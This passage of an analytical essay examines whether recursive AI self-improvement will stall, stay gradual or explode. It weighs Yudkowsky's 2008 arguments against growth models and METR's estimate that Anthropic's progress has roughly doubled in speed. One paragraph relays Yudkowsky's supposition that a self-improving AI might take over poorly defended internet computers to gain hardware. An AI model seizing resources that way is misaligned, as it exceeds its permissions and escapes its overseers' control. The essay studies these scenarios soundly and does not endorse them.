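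A later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The trials showed only a weak loop, much like the one Yudkowsky describes for Engelbart's tools.

Developers at AI companies report much larger gains. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, employees estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Surveys like this can be badly wrong, as the 2025 trial showed. METR (2026) also criticized the small sample and question framing of an Anthropic survey that the company had used in a risk report.

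Even an accurate figure for coding would exaggerate the effect on research as a whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it four times as fast would cut ten hours of work to 6.25, an overall speedup of 1.6 times. Choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results would take as long as before, unless AI sped those up too.

Measuring the models' progress avoids this problem but creates another, because progress can speed up for many reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An important invention like this could produce a burst of progress without any feedback from AI to AI research.

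The most detailed attempt to separate these causes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

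METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

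METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

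Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the assessment to estimate the speedup from AI alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they put it at 1.7 times the historical rate of progress, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They also stressed that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments.

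They now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI company would probably rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. One of their methods assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further speedup from automation, and still reaches that point by the end of 2027.

If METR's estimate is about right, AI has a much stronger effect on AI research than Yudkowsky expected computers to have on chip design. That supports his view that AI is different from a tool like the mouse, because AI can do some of the thinking. The estimate is weaker evidence than a controlled trial, since METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not researchers who had AI with researchers who didn't.

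The speedup has happened more the way Hanson expected. It involves a large company whose employees and AI systems work together, using chips and research from many other organizations. Progress has roughly doubled in speed over a year, rather than exploding within weeks. But Anthropic appears to have accelerated more than the industry as a whole, which could be a sign of the local advantage Yudkowsky predicted. METR offered two more ordinary explanations: its tests may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

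## Must self-improvement either stall or explode?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI working on its own design was very unlikely to make steady progress. He thought a loop running through all five of his levels "should either flatline or blow up." An optimizing compiler flatlines after one gain, and Eurisko did so after a few, because both were much weaker designers than the people who wrote them. An AI would blow up if its improvements were large enough to keep leading to others. Gradual progress would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to a narrow keyhole.

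Yudkowsky's evidence was the history of brains. Natural selection had worked on them with roughly constant force for hundreds of millions of years, and progress looked linear or slightly accelerating. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. The human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate of our build, and the prefrontal cortex six times, so human intelligence did not need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power. Yudkowsky concluded that brains had not become harder to improve, at least up to the human level. People with roughly fixed brains had then produced technology at an exponential rate or faster. He did not see how progress could stay at a human pace if intelligence produced technology that in turn improved intelligence.

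One reader objected that self-improvement must either stall or explode only if nothing in the process slows it as it grows. Yudkowsky asked for an example of something that would slow it, other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out.

### How narrow is the keyhole?

A simple way to test the claim is to let the speed of progress depend on some power of the level already reached, starting from y = 1:

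dy/dt = y^a

| a | Solution | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 4 times the last |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.41 times the last |
| 1 | e^t | same as the last |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 | half the last |

For any a below 1, the solution is (1 + (1 − a)t)^(1/(1 − a)), which eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite at a finite time. So growth neither stops nor explodes for a whole range of values of a, and only pure exponential growth needs an exact value. To stop, a system like this would have to run out of improvements at some level.

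Yudkowsky's claim survives in a weaker form, because he did not require progress to stop completely. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted the next day, he described an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind, and he counted it as flatlined. If an AI could take anywhere from centuries to seconds to improve itself, the speeds people would call gradual are a small part of the range. But this assumes that nothing favors human speeds, and at the start the AI's dependence on people does, because they build it, supply its chips and run many of its experiments.

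Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps. A slowly improving AI might rent a great deal of computing power, or take over poorly defended computers on the internet. Each later improvement would then apply to far more hardware and be more likely to lead to others, just as adding uranium to a pile can push the neutron multiplication factor, k, above 1. He expected another jump when the AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. These are good reasons to expect uneven progress, but it can still take decades.

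The fossil record matters more, and the same equation shows why. Suppose that P is the total amount of optimization that has gone into a brain, and that intelligence grows as y = P^m. Evolution supplied P at a steady rate. A mind that improves itself supplies it at a rate that depends on its own intelligence, so let dP/dt = y. Then:

dy/dt = m · y^(2 − 1/m)

If returns to evolution were linear, then m is 1 and the mind grows exponentially. If m is 2, the exponent is 1.5 and growth goes to infinity in finite time. If m is 1/2, the exponent is zero and the mind improves at a constant rate. Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing linear or slightly better returns, which puts a self-improving mind on the border of an explosion or just past it. A reading with modestly lower returns would put it short of that border.

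### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2008, Yudkowsky made only qualitative predictions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) posed the size of the effect as an open research problem. He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself.

Yudkowsky set out three possible answers. In a "fizzle", exponentially more work brings only linear gains. If 1,000 units of work yield log(1,000), or 6.908, then reinvesting that gain raises the yield only to log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In a "combustion", k stays slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short. He still favored the explosion and still expected a mind either to get stuck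 or to break through. He thought some minds in between might improve slowly and steadily, but that they would be few and would be moving toward the explosion.

He also accepted that no single growth law fits the evidence. In chess, exponential growth in computing power produces a roughly linear rise in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Better software raised ratings much more. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 using 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 using 2.4 billion.

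Yudkowsky later made his argument from human evolution more careful. Fossils show how much time passed, but selection for intelligence may have grown much stronger as our ancestors came to compete by using their brains, so the later steps could have taken far more optimization than their dates suggest. Yudkowsky answered this objection with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. For a 3% advantage and 100,000 individuals, that is a 6% chance and 768 generations. A smaller advantage is less likely to spread and takes longer, so if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, evolution would nearly have stopped. He added that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have been close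 behind us.

The formula limits how far returns in fitness could have fallen, not returns in intelligence. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny mental advantage can bring many more children. Yudkowsky granted this, but thought that finding diminishing returns in the record required a strained reading.

Engineers also face different problems from evolution. Yudkowsky argued that anything blind selection could find should be easier for people with foresight, who can design a freely rotating wheel, which evolution almost never produced. That limits how hard each step can be for engineers, but later steps could still be harder than earlier ones. He imagined engineers taking eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He admitted that this was possible but said it would astonish him. If it did happen, he would conclude that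 the engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some method that didn't carry over to what humans can do.

Another difficulty is that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study how it evolved. Suppose many people each have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. Nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks take no longer on average than the ten-hour ones, so their times don't show which locks were harder. But the hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the whole period. Yudkowsky concluded that the few million years separating us from our apelike ancestors were too short to contain one. A hard step could lie further back, before mice, and he thought it would show up as many different self-improving AIs all getting stuck at the same low level.

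Yudkowsky moved a little toward Hanson on whether an explosion would be local. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so humans pulled further ahead. AI could resemble either case. Open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms, which persuaded him that many AIs improving together was "not completely unthinkable". He still leaned toward one AI pulling ahead, because even a lead of a few days would be decisive if returns were large enough.

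Yudkowsky proposed to settle these disputes in three steps. Researchers would first write each person's position as a set of growth curves and state which curves that person thought history had ruled out. They would then put all the positions into a common model to show readers which assumptions led to which outcomes. Finally, they would assign probabilities to a wide range of curves, update them on the historical evidence, and make predictions from the curves that remained plausible. Even then, he expected mostly yes-or-no answers. His method had changed more than his opinion, and he still expected the answer on FOOM to be yes.

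### Research that feeds research

Economists already had a model that could do part of this work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces many recent models of AI research to one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β is above zero and allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to the growing number of researchers.

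Now suppose that AI does the research, and let A stand for how efficiently its software uses computing power. The amount of AI labor is then the computing power, C, multiplied by A. Substituting C · A for L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the equation dy/dt = y^a again, with a equal to 1 + λ − β. The model explodes if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra AI labor outweighs the growing difficulty of new ideas. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then a is 1.2. If β is 0.9 instead, a is 0.8. The sixth doubling takes half as long as the first in the explosive case and twice as long in the other. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from the first doubling or two alone.

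Ord argues that models like this make an explosion look too easy because they treat feedback as instantaneous. Each trip around the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. The generation time made a large difference in Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's pile, where the neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them came from slow decays. With the same k and only fast neutrons, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

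When a = 2, the level goes to infinity at t = 1. If improvements arrive once per unit of time instead of continuously, the level goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, which is extremely fast growth but finite at every step. Ord proves that such a process can reach infinity in finite time only if the loops shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. He considers this very unlikely. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months and a new way of making chips takes decades.

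He finds it plausible that progress will instead grow exponentially at a human pace at first, then accelerate as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as improvements run out. This path needs no finely tuned law of diminishing returns, so it counts against the keyhole argument. It might not feel gradual, because if AI sped up research tenfold and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

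### Estimates and the compute bottleneck

The values of λ and β in these models have to be measured. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth studied the case in which AI companies get no more chips and all the progress comes from better software. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that such estimates could be wrong because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Some past software progress may therefore have depended on growing computing power, and progress would slow if that growth stopped. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress over a few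 months, when computing power changes little. He asks the companies to publish the data needed to check this.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable at the time. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that algorithms would matter more than hardware. However, Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Finding the right algorithm can take a lot of computing power for experiments, even if training the final model takes fairly little.

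The main objection to an explosion driven by software alone is that research also needs compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times the labor with the same number of chips makes research only about 3.5 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.55 on labor in Jones's equation, software alone can produce an explosion only if β is below 0.55.

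Tadepalli applied the model to METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. He reduced AI's share to less than half after accounting for a company's strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. The split depends partly on how the contributions are counted, since AI's help may be why the extra chips were worth buying. But the source of the acceleration affects how fast the loop can run, because a loop that depends on buying more chips is limited by how quickly factories can supply them.

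Even good measurements would not settle whether an explosion is coming. Ord points out that this depends on how returns behave over the whole course of self-improvement, and that growth that is slow in one stretch can speed up later. Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

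### The outcomes Yudkowsky ruled out

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, posted on 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed outcomes he thought should not happen. In one, a crude self-modifying AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In another, the AI mostly doesn't modify itself, and programmers push it to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond. It never gains insight into its own workings, and it keeps improving smoothly without an explosion.

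Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might push such an AI smoothly as far as average human ability. He thought this less likely than an AI that took off on its own, and said it would count against him to some degree. This is close to what happened with language models. Engineers built them with more data, more chips and better training methods, and the models passed average human ability at many tasks before they contributed much to their own design.

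The outcome he ruled out goes further, and it has not yet happened. The best models far outperform most people in some technical fields, but they are also starting to do AI research, so it is no longer clear that they lack insight into how AI works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as having begun to automate more of their own development. If AI comes to do most of that work and progress still rises smoothly for years, Yudkowsky's prediction will have failed.

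The recent acceleration could be an early sign of the explosion Yudkowsky expected, but progress also sped up by about as much around April 2024, when AI could do little to speed up research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that earlier speedup in the best scores from any company. After METR's report on Anthropic, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compared the companies separately. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's scores followed a nearly straight line before and after its speedup. nostalgebraist suspected that both had made the same one-time gain from training reasoning models, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

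A strong feedback loop should produce further accelerations, so a second break in Anthropic's trend would be better evidence of such a loop than the first. Only about a year has passed, so the data can't yet rule out a strong loop. The comparison is also relevant to locality, because OpenAI took the lead after its speedup and Anthropic caught up after its own.

Yudkowsky also ruled out the future he thought Hanson expected, a large population of specialized AIs that could match people only as a group. He compared it to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He argued that human skills share so much machinery that an AI able to do biology research could learn many other jobs too. He was largely right, since the leading models are general. A single model can write code, summarize a contract and tutor a student, though its abilities are uneven.

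In September 2021 Yudkowsky still thought that an AI would quite probably improve itself to far beyond human ability once it reached a high enough level, unless someone had built it to stay under control. He thought that level should not be very far above human. His forecast makes recursion important mainly after AI reaches human level. It does not require recursion for the progress up to that point, most of which AI has now made through the work of human researchers.
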